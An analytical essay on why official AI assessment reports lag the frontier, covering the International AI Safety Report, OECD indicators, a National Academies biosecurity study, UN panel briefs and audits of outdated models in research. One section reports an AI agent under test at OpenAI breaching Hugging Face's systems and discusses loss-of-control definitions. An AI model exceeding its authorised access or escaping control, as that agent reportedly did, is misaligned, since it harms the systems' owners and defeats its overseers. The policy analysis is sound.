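As long as the text is finished (F) before the summit (D), faster work does not bring the release forward. Suppose a team cuts four weeks from its review but keeps its old cut-off. The finished text then waits an extra four weeks for the summit, and the evidence is as old at release as it would have been anyway. Moving the cut-off four weeks later would bring the figures about 14% closer to the frontier, assuming a doubling time of 131 days. A secretariat that wants fresher reports should therefore plan backwards from the summit and set the cut-off as late as the remaining steps allow.

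Publishing as soon as the text is ready would also avoid the wait for a summit. But a summit brings together ministers with a reason to read the report, and its fixed date forces the committee to stop arguing. The UN panel probably would not have finished in 120 days without a fixed deadline.

### The OECD's capability indicators

*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that the OECD spent five years developing the indicators, which rate AI in nine domains, with contributions from more than 50 experts. The OECD released them on 3 June 2025, but the ratings describe the best systems of November 2024.

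The OECD experts put AI at level 3 in four domains: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. They put it at level 2 in the other five: problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. The most advanced language models they cite for these ratings are GPT-4o and a preview of o1, an early "reasoning" model from OpenAI. They thought even the o1 preview was too brittle for level 3 in problem solving.

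By June 2025, OpenAI had released o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1. The OECD's overview cites both models and refers readers to the full version of the indicators for whether the judgement still holds. The OECD left AI agents released in 2025 to the next edition. The leading model's time horizon, as measured by METR, grew about fivefold between the ratings and their release.

Nobody can convert that increase into OECD levels. Each level covers a wide range, so a rating may stay correct through several doublings of the time horizon. This helps a slow institution, because a broad category goes out of date more slowly than a number, but officials who look only at the levels may miss a year in which capabilities changed a great deal.

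The ratings aged only during the six or seven months between the rating date and publication. The five years of development did not make them older, and the experts can reuse the scales. The next edition's ratings could be much more current if the OECD collects new judgements shortly before publication and keeps the scales mostly unchanged.

The OECD may have to revise its AI capability scales. The first version is a beta, and the OECD concedes that its treatment of hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, may need harmonising. On one scale AI overcomes the problem only at level 5, while on another it can critically evaluate knowledge at level 3. A longer review might have resolved this before release. The OECD published first and then answered reviewers' early criticism in a technical volume, OECD (2025), which seems a sensible order for a new measure with no treaty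 or budget attached.

The ratings may also stay in use longer than the OECD intended. In a later paper, the OECD matched the indicators to the demands of different occupations. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes the result as a comparison with current AI capabilities, but any rating carried over unchanged from the first edition would still describe AI as of November 2024.

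### The National Academies and AI in the life sciences

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI directed the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biological risks. The study's committee of 12 experts first met on 14 June 2024. The National Academies list 18 meetings up to 8 November, often weekly, and only three more before the report came out in March 2025. The committee probably had most of a draft by November and spent the winter on review and revision.

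The Academies' report concluded that no available AI tool could design a virus from scratch, and that no known dataset could train one to do so. Fuller (2025) put it more simply in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, the Academies' news release of 14 March, writing that no AI tool could design "a completely new virus". The Academies scheduled congressional briefings on the report for March, April and May.

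On 17 September 2025, about six months after the news release, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) reported the first working virus genomes written by generative AI. The viruses infect only bacteria. According to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*, the researchers made 16 working viruses modelled on a natural one, and some infected bacteria at least as well as the original. Asimov Press adds that there had been little evidence until then that AI could design a viable genome.

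Whether this result refutes the committee's conclusion depends on what "from scratch" means. The researchers started from an existing virus, and their experiment did not involve diseases that could spread among people, which were the committee's main concern. Read strictly, the conclusion may well still have been correct. But an official who had taken it to mean that AI could not yet write a working virus genome would have been wrong by September.

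Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, the last-named author of the new study, had been the committee's consultant and had written its background paper on AI models, so poor access to expertise does not explain this. When progress comes in jumps, whether a report includes the latest one depends partly on luck, and a faster process would not have helped here. If the committee had skipped its winter review and published in November, the same sentence would have been out of date after ten months instead of six. If it had taken half a year longer, it could have included the new result.

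How long the sentence stayed in use mattered more, since the Academies do not update old reports. In February 2026, nearly five months after the experiment, a University of Virginia blog post, *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), still presented the committee's conclusion as a description of current AI capabilities.

The National Academies committee had expected its assessment to become outdated. It recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models, monitor for specific developments and respond when one occurred. For example, if an AI model could predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce, officials should assess the risk of its use for weapons. The September result was close enough to that description to justify reassessing the risk. Officials could have done so without waiting for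 a new consensus study, provided that someone was assigned to monitor these developments.

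## Shorter formats and what speed costs in rigour

A committee that needs a year for a full report can publish shorter documents in between. The AI panels have so far published a note from the chair, short updates on selected subjects and a brief about a single incident. None went through all the checks that a full report does. How much that matters depends on which checks catch errors. Some well-known mistakes, in reports written quickly and slowly, help to show which ones do.

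### The chair's note

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. Bengio's note about it came out 40 days later, at the front of the first full safety report, which the UK government published. The note takes up two pages of a volume whose references begin on page 230. Although 96 experts contributed to the report, Bengio wrote the note in the first person, and it carries only his title as chair. He also mentioned R1, which DeepSeek had released nine days before publication. He asked readers to keep the newer capabilities in mind when reading the chapters' risk assessments.

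The note had to rely on OpenAI for most of o3's scores, and one of them now looks weaker. OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Bengio included that test in the note's chart. But in October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score was about 10% at the start of that year and was now 25%. They had probably switched to independent results. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI's reported score came from a different version, which used more computing power.

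Bengio had warned that extra computing power helped o3's scores, so the chart was not false, but anyone who took it as a guide to OpenAI's upcoming product would have expected too much. A few more weeks of review would probably not have exposed the difference. The ARC Prize Foundation published its abstract reasoning test results for o3 on the day of the announcement, but Epoch AI's FrontierMath result came only after the general release in April.

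### The Key Updates

The Key Updates are closer to ordinary reports. According to Bengio and colleagues, they were meant to add newer evidence while keeping the main report's standards, expert input and international backing. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had two lead writers and 16 others, while the next full edition had a team of over 30. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had the same lead writers and 11 others, and covered only safeguards and risk management. The international advisory panel gave technical feedback on both.

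The main thing the updates lack is wide outside review. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations as reviewers, besides dozens of individuals. The first update has no such list and acknowledges comments from five people, and the second acknowledges comments from three. Companies can correct mistakes about their own models, but they also have an interest in how a report describes them, so leaving them out of a short update is not purely a loss.

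The second update contains an error that another reader might have caught. A chart is captioned as covering models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but it includes GPT-5, released in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September. The error is harmless there, but a wrong date in a table of capabilities could make progress look faster or slower than it was.

The timing of an update matters as much as its length. The first two full editions came out 370 days apart. If n updates divide an interval of T days into equal parts, and the time horizon doubles every d days, then between one text and the next it grows by a factor of

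2^(T/((n + 1) × d))

With a doubling time of 131 days, the factor is 7.1 without updates, 2.7 with one, 1.9 with two and 1.6 with three. The first update brings most of the benefit. In practice, it came out on 15 October 2025, after 259 days, when the factor had already reached 3.9. The second followed in November but did not revise the capability figures, so it did not reduce this part of the lag.

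### The UN panel's brief

In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised thematic briefs on developments as they arose. On 22 July, Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that an AI agent OpenAI was testing had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The panel published a brief in response 61 days later, on 21 September.

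The panel benefited from more than half of that time because more evidence became available. OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August. Sabin (2026) drew on it in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* to report that the company had missed several warning signs. METR also investigated independently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists both companies' disclosures and METR's investigation among its evidence. A brief written in July would have had little to draw on besides OpenAI's first statement.

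The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's term for a text that its official editors have not finished editing. The label does not indicate whether experts have reviewed the text. The panel promises to post later versions at the same link and list the earlier ones, so readers will be able to see what changed. The format resembles the "special ad hoc reports" in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*.

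| Format | Time to publication | Writers | Outside comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's note, January 2025 | 40 days after the o3 announcement | the chair | none listed |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | 69 days after GPT-5's release | 18 | advisory panel, senior advisers, 5 others |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | no single event | 13 | advisory panel, senior advisers, 3 others |
| UN brief, September 2026 | 61 days after the first reports of the breach | panel of 40 | informal consultation allowed |
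| Full safety report, February 2026 | 64 days after the evidence cut-off | over 30 | advisory panel, senior advisers, 18 companies, about 30 civil society groups, many individuals |

The short formats take almost as long to get from event to publication as the full report takes from cut-off to publication. They help because nobody has to wait for the next edition. A panel could therefore review its briefs fairly thoroughly and still give governments most of the benefit.

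### Whether the incident overtook the February statement

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote about loss of control that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". They defined loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The later incident at Hugging Face did not refute them by that definition, because people stopped it.

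The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used a broader definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), where loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The incident comes much closer to meeting that definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, uses a still broader one, which requires only that developers cannot reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Some models arguably already met it in February. Much of the difference between the three texts is in how they define loss of control, so anyone who compares them without their definitions will mistake it for a reversal of opinion.

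The February statement held up better than the reasons behind it. Bengio's team named three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and an environment that gives the system the opportunity. They had seen the relevant behaviours only in rudimentary form, in specific laboratory settings, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. In September Bengio, now speaking for the UN panel, named nearly the same conditions and said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The February judgement still holds under its own definition, but officials could no longer take it to mean that nothing of the kind happened outside experiments.

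The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

Meanwhile, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, repeated the older sentence that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control, citing the safety report. The drafting may have ended before the breach became public, but the repetition still made a statement based on evidence from before December 2025 look current in the summer of 2026. A new brief from another body does not correct the sentence in documents that have already repeated it.

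Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) find other faults in the UN brief. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the panel treated a company's poor security and oversight as a mystery about the model, and paid too little attention to legal liability. They also object to wording that gives the agents human motives, such as a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group. The panel had explained that such words were shorthand for observable behaviour, but the critics say it then wrote as if they meant more than that.

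Another week of editing could probably have fixed the wording. The choice of case and the weight given to liability are judgements, and the same panel might well have made them again on a longer schedule. Reviewers who specialise in corporate law or security engineering would have helped more than extra time.

### The Iraq estimate

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons is the obvious warning against haste. The heads of the US intelligence agencies approved it on 1 October, about three weeks after senators asked for it. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it.

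But the worst evidence was older than the estimate. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whose stories American analysts had been receiving since 2000. No American intelligence officer had questioned him about them. Analysts had been arguing since 2001 over whether Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium or to make rockets. When they wrote the estimate in a hurry, analysts relied on views they had held for a year or more, and the committee blamed poor analysis and a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

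Another source for the mobile laboratories was an Iraqi major. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but the estimate still included his reporting. Haste may explain this error better. A search for withdrawn reports should have caught it in an afternoon. But Secretary of State Colin Powell used both men's claims in his speech to the UN in February 2003, four months after the estimate. That was plenty of time to find the warning, so the missing step was the search itself.

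### The Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC's most famous mistake came from a process that took years. In the Asia chapter of its 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change, the IPCC wrote that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 *New Scientist* article based on an interview with a glaciologist. No peer-reviewed study supported the date. It may also have come partly from a 1996 report that projected a large worldwide loss of glaciers by 2350.

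During review, the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was, and an expert pointed to research on glaciers in the Karakoram that were not shrinking. The authors left the date in. In 2010, a review of the IPCC by the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, concluded that the authors had not adequately considered some of the comments. The IPCC already had review editors to make sure they did, but people failed to follow the procedure.

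The IPCC acknowledged the error in January 2010, nearly three years after publication. The claim was in the long chapter, not in the Summary for Policymakers. The IPCC allowed sources without peer review but expected authors to check them critically. Tracing the citations back to an interview would have taken a day or two.

### The disowned preprint

In November 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) circulated *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* as a preprint, a paper made public before a journal has reviewed it. It reported on over 1,000 scientists at a large company's materials laboratory, where those with an AI tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The paper appeared to provide a measurement that had been missing, of AI's effect on real research.

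On 16 May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research. In January, a computer scientist with experience of materials science had raised doubts with Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two leading MIT economists who had publicly praised the work. The economists took those doubts to the university. Acemoglu was a senior adviser to the first safety report. The preprint was about a month old when the report's writing period ended, and a drafter who asked a leading economist about it then would probably have heard that it was excellent.

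For about six months, any official report could have cited the preprint in good faith. Waiting for a journal might have prevented that, but journal reviewers usually work from what an author sends them and might not have discovered that the data were unreliable. Finding that out required asking which laboratory was involved and whether it could confirm the experiment. Committees could ask such questions themselves about the few studies on which a main finding depends.

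A general ban on preprints would exclude valuable evidence in this field. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) concluded after an expert meeting that an emphasis on peer review rules out the newest information that AI companies hold. Bengio's reports compromise by accepting company publications and marking them with an asterisk in the references, which takes almost no time. But the asterisk only identifies sources with an interest in the result, so it would not have flagged a university student's paper.

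### References that did not exist

Several government reports in 2025 cited works that did not exist. The White House published a report on children's health on 22 May, 14 weeks after President Trump ordered it. The news site NOTUS found seven references to studies that did not appear to exist, and the *Washington Post* found that some web addresses contained markers pointing to OpenAI's software. The White House blamed formatting and replaced the references.

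The Australian government paid the consulting company Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of a welfare compliance system, which took about seven months. A university researcher noticed invented references in the report, which also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte returned part of the fee and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model. In Canada, a plan for schools in Newfoundland and Labrador took 18 months, and CBC News found that it had at least 15 citations to non-existent works. Academics suspected that AI had produced these citations.

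The work in these three cases took between 14 weeks and a year and a half, which suggests that haste was not the main cause. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, and people may have rushed the reference lists at the end of a long project. Still, all three publications evidently contain references that nobody had opened. The duplicate references in the UN panel's July report are a much milder problem, since those works exist.

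### What medicine has measured

Medicine has dealt with the same trade-off for decades and has measured parts of it. A systematic review collects all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance, and usually takes over a year. Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, followed 100 such reviews and looked for new evidence important enough to justify an update. The median review went five and a half years before it needed one, but 23% needed one within two years, and 7% already needed one on the day they were published. Medical reviews can therefore be out of date at publication, as AI reports can, but AI reports stay current for far less than five and a half years.

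Rapid reviews save time by skipping steps, for example by having one person instead of two decide which studies are relevant. The randomised trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner et al., 2020) found that two reviewers missed about 3%. A second reviewer is therefore valuable, and because the two can work at the same time, the check adds more labour than delay.

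Searching fewer databases seems to do less damage. In *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches* (2018), Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues repeated 60 medical reviews with shorter searches to see whether the conclusions would have changed. They judged some of these searches acceptable for people who could accept less certainty and a small risk of reaching the opposite conclusion. They recommended the full search for decisions that need high certainty.

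Living reviews keep the method of a systematic review, but the team repeats its search at fixed intervals, often monthly, adds any new studies and revises the conclusions when the evidence justifies it. The World Health Organization ran its guideline on covid-19 drugs this way. It recommended steroids for severe cases on 2 September 2020, 78 days after British researchers announced their trial results, and advised against the drug remdesivir that November, 36 days after a large trial appeared as a preprint. In 2022, after more trials, it recommended remdesivir for some patients, and doctors could see why the advice had changed.

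These drug trials addressed narrow questions with countable outcomes, such as how many patients died. The general dangers of AI are harder to reduce to such questions. But a table of time horizons or success rates on hacking tests could work as a living review, with a committee revising its interpretation less often.

The medical evidence on preprints is fairly favourable. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley et al., 2022) compared preprints from early 2020 with their journal versions. The conclusions stayed essentially the same in 83% of papers about covid-19 and 93% of other life sciences papers. The sample includes only preprints that reached a journal, so it excludes work like the MIT student's, which may have been the worst.

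Even these rates add up across a report. If each preprint has a chance q of a changed conclusion, and the changes are independent, the chance that at least one of k preprints changes is

1 − (1 − q)^k

A fast report built on ten preprints has a 52% chance of including at least one conclusion that later changes if q = 7%, and an 84% chance if q = 17%, even if every preprint was a reasonable source on its own. Its writers should decide before publication who will watch for such changes and where the correction will appear.

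### Which checks a committee can shorten

A committee can publish before final editing and translation if it labels the text as unedited and posts later versions at the same address. A short update does not need dozens of companies and organisations to review it if a few specialists cover every subject in it, including the legal and practical ones. The committee can also search less widely for evidence that a capability exists, because one sound demonstration is enough, but it needs the wider search before claiming that something does not exist or cannot yet happen.

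Waiting for journal publication delays a report more than any other check in this field. If time horizons double every 131 days, a six-month wait would leave the report's figures too low by a further factor of 2.6. Committees that don't wait can make up for most of the lost scrutiny by asking two people to examine each important preprint and by contacting whoever supplied its data.

Tracing sources takes little time by comparison. Suppose a report has 1,000 references and it takes ten minutes to open each one, check that it has not been retracted and compare it with the sentence it supports. Five people could finish in a little over four working days, during which the frontier would move by about 2%. These checks would have exposed the invented studies, the glacier date and the fabricator's reports. Reviewers' objections to a main finding also need an answer that somebody other than the author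 has read. For a brief on a single incident, all this might take one day, which even the schedule for the 2002 estimate could have accommodated.

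## Research that is out of date when it is cited

A committee can check that every cited study exists and supports the draft, but may still miss that the researchers tested a two-year-old model. A report that relies on such studies can be out of date when drafting begins. Suppose researchers choose a model in January, partly because it is cheap, test it in March, and submit a paper in May, which a journal publishes in November. A committee that starts work in December then reads about a model that was already behind the frontier in January.

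The literature lag is the gap between the models tested in published research and the frontier models available when that research is published. It is included in the first part of a claim's age, which was set at zero in the calculation for the February 2026 safety report.

### The Frontier Lag audit

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this distance across thousands of papers. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned large language models or named a well-known model. Of the 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 that tested at least one named model on a practical task and gave a numerical result. These papers cover medicine, law, education, coding, scientific reasoning and other fields. The researchers used a DeepSeek model to extract the details from titles and abstracts, and coded a sample by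 hand to check its output.

To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on this scale and GPT-5 has 150. Only differences between models mean anything. For each paper, the audit calculates

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

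The formula ignores unreleased models, so even a paper with no gap may be behind the true frontier.

The median paper was 10.45 points behind the frontier, among the 12,668 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could score. That gap is about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was about ten months behind.

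The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, so the models in papers were improving at roughly two thirds of the frontier's speed. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The gap probably narrowed in 2024 because few clearly better models appeared for a while after GPT-4's release in March 2023, which gave researchers time to catch up.

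In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, or about 9%, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or something older. That share is uncertain because only 174 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others said "ChatGPT" without giving a version, which the audit counted as GPT-3.5. Gringras and Salahshoor checked this assumption on 189 papers whose full text named the model, and found that the assumption had made the gap too large in 119 and too small in none. When they dropped every paper that mentioned ChatGPT without a version, the median gap for the whole audit fell to 7.49 points.

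### Older models, cheaper versions and missing settings

A paper can fall behind in three ways. Temporal lag comes from testing a model after better ones have appeared. Tier lag comes from testing a weaker version when the same company sells a stronger one of about the same age, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Researchers may also omit the settings they used, so readers cannot tell how much of the model's ability the test brought out.

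Gringras and Salahshoor found a median tier lag of 12.63 points in 4,014 papers, counting only versions released within 90 days of each other. For 2,588 of those papers, the audit compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, which it dates exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, which excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54. The calculation includes only papers for which a stronger version existed, so it measures how large tier lag is when it occurs but gives little information about how often it occurs.

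Test settings can affect results as much as the choice of model. Many recent models can work through a problem step by step before answering, or use tools such as a web browser, and they may do much worse with these features turned off. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts reported whether it was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% of full texts reported whether the model had access to any. A committee reading about a failure often cannot tell whether it was caused by the model or by the way the model was tested.

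Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and remove advantages in nine steps, until 9.9% remains. They estimated six of the steps from other comparisons, and the other three also involve switching to an older model, so the result illustrates how far a score could fall but does not measure the effect of settings alone.

### Uncertain test dates

The size of the headline gap depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the full texts in the audit gave a date. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. The 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score had a median gap of only 3.52 points, or about three and a half months of frontier progress. At least a quarter of these papers tested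 a model at the public frontier.

This smaller figure deserves as much weight as the larger one. If the 746 papers are typical, researchers choose fairly current models and most of the lag builds up afterwards. They may not be typical, since 28% of medical papers gave a test date and only 5% of coding papers did. Researchers who record their test dates may also choose their models more carefully. Changing the assumed delay from zero to a year is enough to lower the median from 14.84 points to 3.83.

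The uncertainty matters less to someone drafting an official report, who needs to know how far behind the frontier a model is when the paper comes out. The figure of 14.84 points, or about 14 months of progress, approximates that gap, because with no assumed delay the audit compares nearly every model with the frontier on publication day. If the real delays were longer than 180 days, researchers chose better models than the headline figure implies and publication took longer, but the models were just as far behind when the papers appeared. The assumption about ChatGPT still makes the 14.84-point figure somewhat too high.

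Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a paper is not wrong just because it tested a model far behind the frontier. They did not repeat any experiments, and a newer model might fail in the same way as the old one. They also compared papers with discouraging conclusions to other papers and found no clear difference in how far behind the tested models were. An official therefore cannot assume that a negative finding came from an old model, and has to check which model the paper tested.

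### The age of the evidence in days

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, used a simpler measure, the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tested it. Across 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026, the newest model each study tested was a median of 281 days old (about nine months), with a range of 11 to 939 days. In 35 of the studies, at least one of the tested models already had a public successor, and only three clearly repeated any tests with a newer model.

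Iacono selected the 40 studies for variety and without a fixed search method, so the sample cannot show what is normal in the field. No second person checked the coding, and Iacono completed the paper in two days with the help of an OpenAI model. The measure uses only the newest model in each study, so a study whose results come mostly from older models looks more current than it is.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026. The time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication rose from about four months to 18 (1.33 to 6.08 quarters). Some of that rise was inevitable, because ChatGPT was only weeks old when the period began. But researchers' switch to newer models offset only 56% of the ageing that would have occurred if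 they had kept using the same mix of models.

Randomised trials, which medical committees usually trust most, tested models that were a median of 4.6 quarters (nearly 14 months) older than those in other studies. A rule that favours the best-designed research can therefore also favour older models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference to researchers' choice of model, not to the length of trials. Among studies of models still under development, they found no difference between trials and other designs. If they are right, trials could test newer models without becoming shorter or less careful.

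### How old results enter official reports

The sourcing rules for official reports mostly concern quality and independence. Bengio and colleagues, for example, put an asterisk next to company publications and any paper with more than half of its authors at a for-profit AI company. Readers can learn from the reference list who did the research, but usually not which model they tested or when.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general, and the share has been rising. A drafter who copies such a conclusion into an official report turns an old result about one product into a claim about what AI can do now.

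The table lists some of the evidence behind the chapter on current capabilities by Bengio and colleagues, published in February 2026.

| Claim | Newest model tested | Model's release |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores over 90% on undergraduate exam questions | o1 | September 2024 |
| AI scores over 80% on graduate science questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 |
| AI has a 50% success rate on software tasks of just over two hours | GPT-5 | August 2025 |
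| AI raises productivity in customer service | a GPT-3 model, in one of five cited studies | 2020 |
| Irrelevant details lower AI's accuracy on maths problems | o1-preview | September 2024 |
| A pop-up can derail an AI agent's task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 |
| AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 |

A study's publication year can make its evidence look newer than it is. The customer service study appeared in a journal in 2025, about five years after the release of the model family it tested. These seven claims were hand-picked, so they cannot show how old the chapter's evidence is on average, and the chapter also has a chart of benchmark scores up to November 2025.

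Reported failures also go out of date more easily than reported successes. If o1 could answer 90% of a set of exam questions in 2024, the best models of 2026 can almost certainly answer at least that many, but a failure reported in 2024 may no longer occur. Newer models may still be distracted by irrelevant details or pop-ups, but tests of o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cannot establish that. Old research therefore tends to make AI look weaker than it is, especially when it is cited to show what AI cannot do.

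Forecasts can also be out of date when they rely on older research. Bengio and colleagues use a seven-month doubling time from a March 2025 paper to project that AI will complete tasks of several hours, at an 80% success rate, by 2027. Starting from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025, that rate gives about two hours at the beginning of 2027, compared with about six hours for a doubling time of 131 days. The series' October 2025 update had already implied the faster rate for tasks completed at a 50% success rate.

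### Judging whether a claim is still current

Iacono proposes judging each claim separately by how well its evidence still supports it after the models change. Test scores, rankings and statements that AI can or cannot do something are the most likely to need updating after a major release. Claims about a product's cost, speed or refusals can go out of date even sooner, because a company can change these without releasing a new model. A model's typical errors may persist even as its overall score improves. Findings about people and institutions, such as whether students trust an AI tutor, often last longer, although they still depend partly on what the model can do.

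By this standard, the study of customer service staff may still be useful for understanding how workers take up an AI assistant, but it is a poor guide to how much a current one would help them. A paper published 20 days ago can be less current than one from last year if it describes a single product's score as a fact about AI. Iacono has not tested whether different reviewers would classify the same claims in the same way, and gives no expiry dates. Even so, the scheme could help a committee with little time decide what to check first, starting with the age of the model behind every claim that AI cannot do something.

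### What could make the evidence more current

The easiest remedy is better reporting. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers the exact model version, the test dates, reasoning and tool settings, the prompts and the number of runs. They want journals to reject without review any paper that omits one of three items: the model version, whether the paper claims to describe the frontier or only a particular class of model, and the reasoning mode, if there is one. Most authors could supply all three in about two sentences.

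Such a checklist sacrifices almost no rigour, but it makes the lag visible without reducing it. It also, oddly, does not require the test date, although missing dates are the main weakness of the audit itself. A separate specification does require the date, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two versions. A committee would find the date more useful than a statement of which class of model the authors had in mind.

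Iacono also suggests that when a journal accepts a paper, its authors add a note listing newer models and the conclusions they might affect. For important claims that are likely to change, they would rerun a small set of cases on a newer model and publish the results next to the original analysis. They would choose these cases in advance and include hard and safety-critical ones. A committee could ask for such a rerun of the few studies on which a main finding depends. However, a small set could miss a change, and nobody has yet shown that these partial reruns predict the result of a full one.

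Researchers could also test better models if someone paid for access. Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to do this, and warn that otherwise a few rich laboratories with close ties to industry may do most of the testing that matters. Developers could provide free access instead, but researchers who rely on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it. Public grants avoid that dependence, but only help with models whose developers sell access.

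Neither audit measured why researchers choose the models they do, so it is unclear how much difference money would make. Iacono found three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. Cost may explain that, but so may habit or a wish to compare results with earlier work.

Relying more on preprints would probably bring the largest gain. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, the median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints, a difference of about nine months of frontier progress. In Iacono's sample, the newest model was a median of 395 days old in journal articles and 56 in preprints, a difference of about 11 months. Preprints and journal articles tend to come from different fields, so a committee that switched to preprints would gain less than this. But even half of the nine-month difference is more than twice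 the 64 days between the February 2026 report's evidence cut-off and its publication.

Preprints get weaker review, and the MIT student's disowned preprint shows how bad the result can be. Company results can be even more recent, since a developer can publish them on the day of release, but they are the least independent, and the developer can leave out whatever looks bad. Some company research is still unflattering to AI, including the paper on irrelevant details in maths problems, which has an asterisk because most of its authors worked at Apple.

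Iacono suggests using preprints for test results that are marked with a date and that authors can update, and journals for reviewing conclusions meant to last. A committee could similarly use preprints and company results to judge current capabilities, after checking the important results itself, and require peer review for evidence about effects on patients, students or workers, which goes out of date more slowly. It would then give up some review mainly where delay matters most. To check company results, it would still need outsiders who can run the same tests on the same model.

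## Drafters who cannot see the newest systems

The developer of a frontier model decides who may test it before release, and most people who draft consensus reports don't work for the developer. They can read what the company publishes and pay to use the models it sells. To learn about a newer model, they need to hear from someone who has seen it and is free to talk about it.

### Who writes the reports

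Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers for the 2026 safety report, not counting the chair. Fourteen work at universities, and five at public or academic institutes such as Inria in France and the Alan Turing Institute in London. Twelve are at non-profits and similar bodies, including Epoch AI and the Carnegie Endowment, and two are independent. None of the writers or the 24 senior advisers names an AI developer as an employer. The list covers only current posts, so it doesn't show who used to work at a developer.

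Developers took part as reviewers, and the 18 companies in the acknowledgements include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their staff could point out that a passage was out of date, but they chose how much to explain, and the writers still needed citable evidence.

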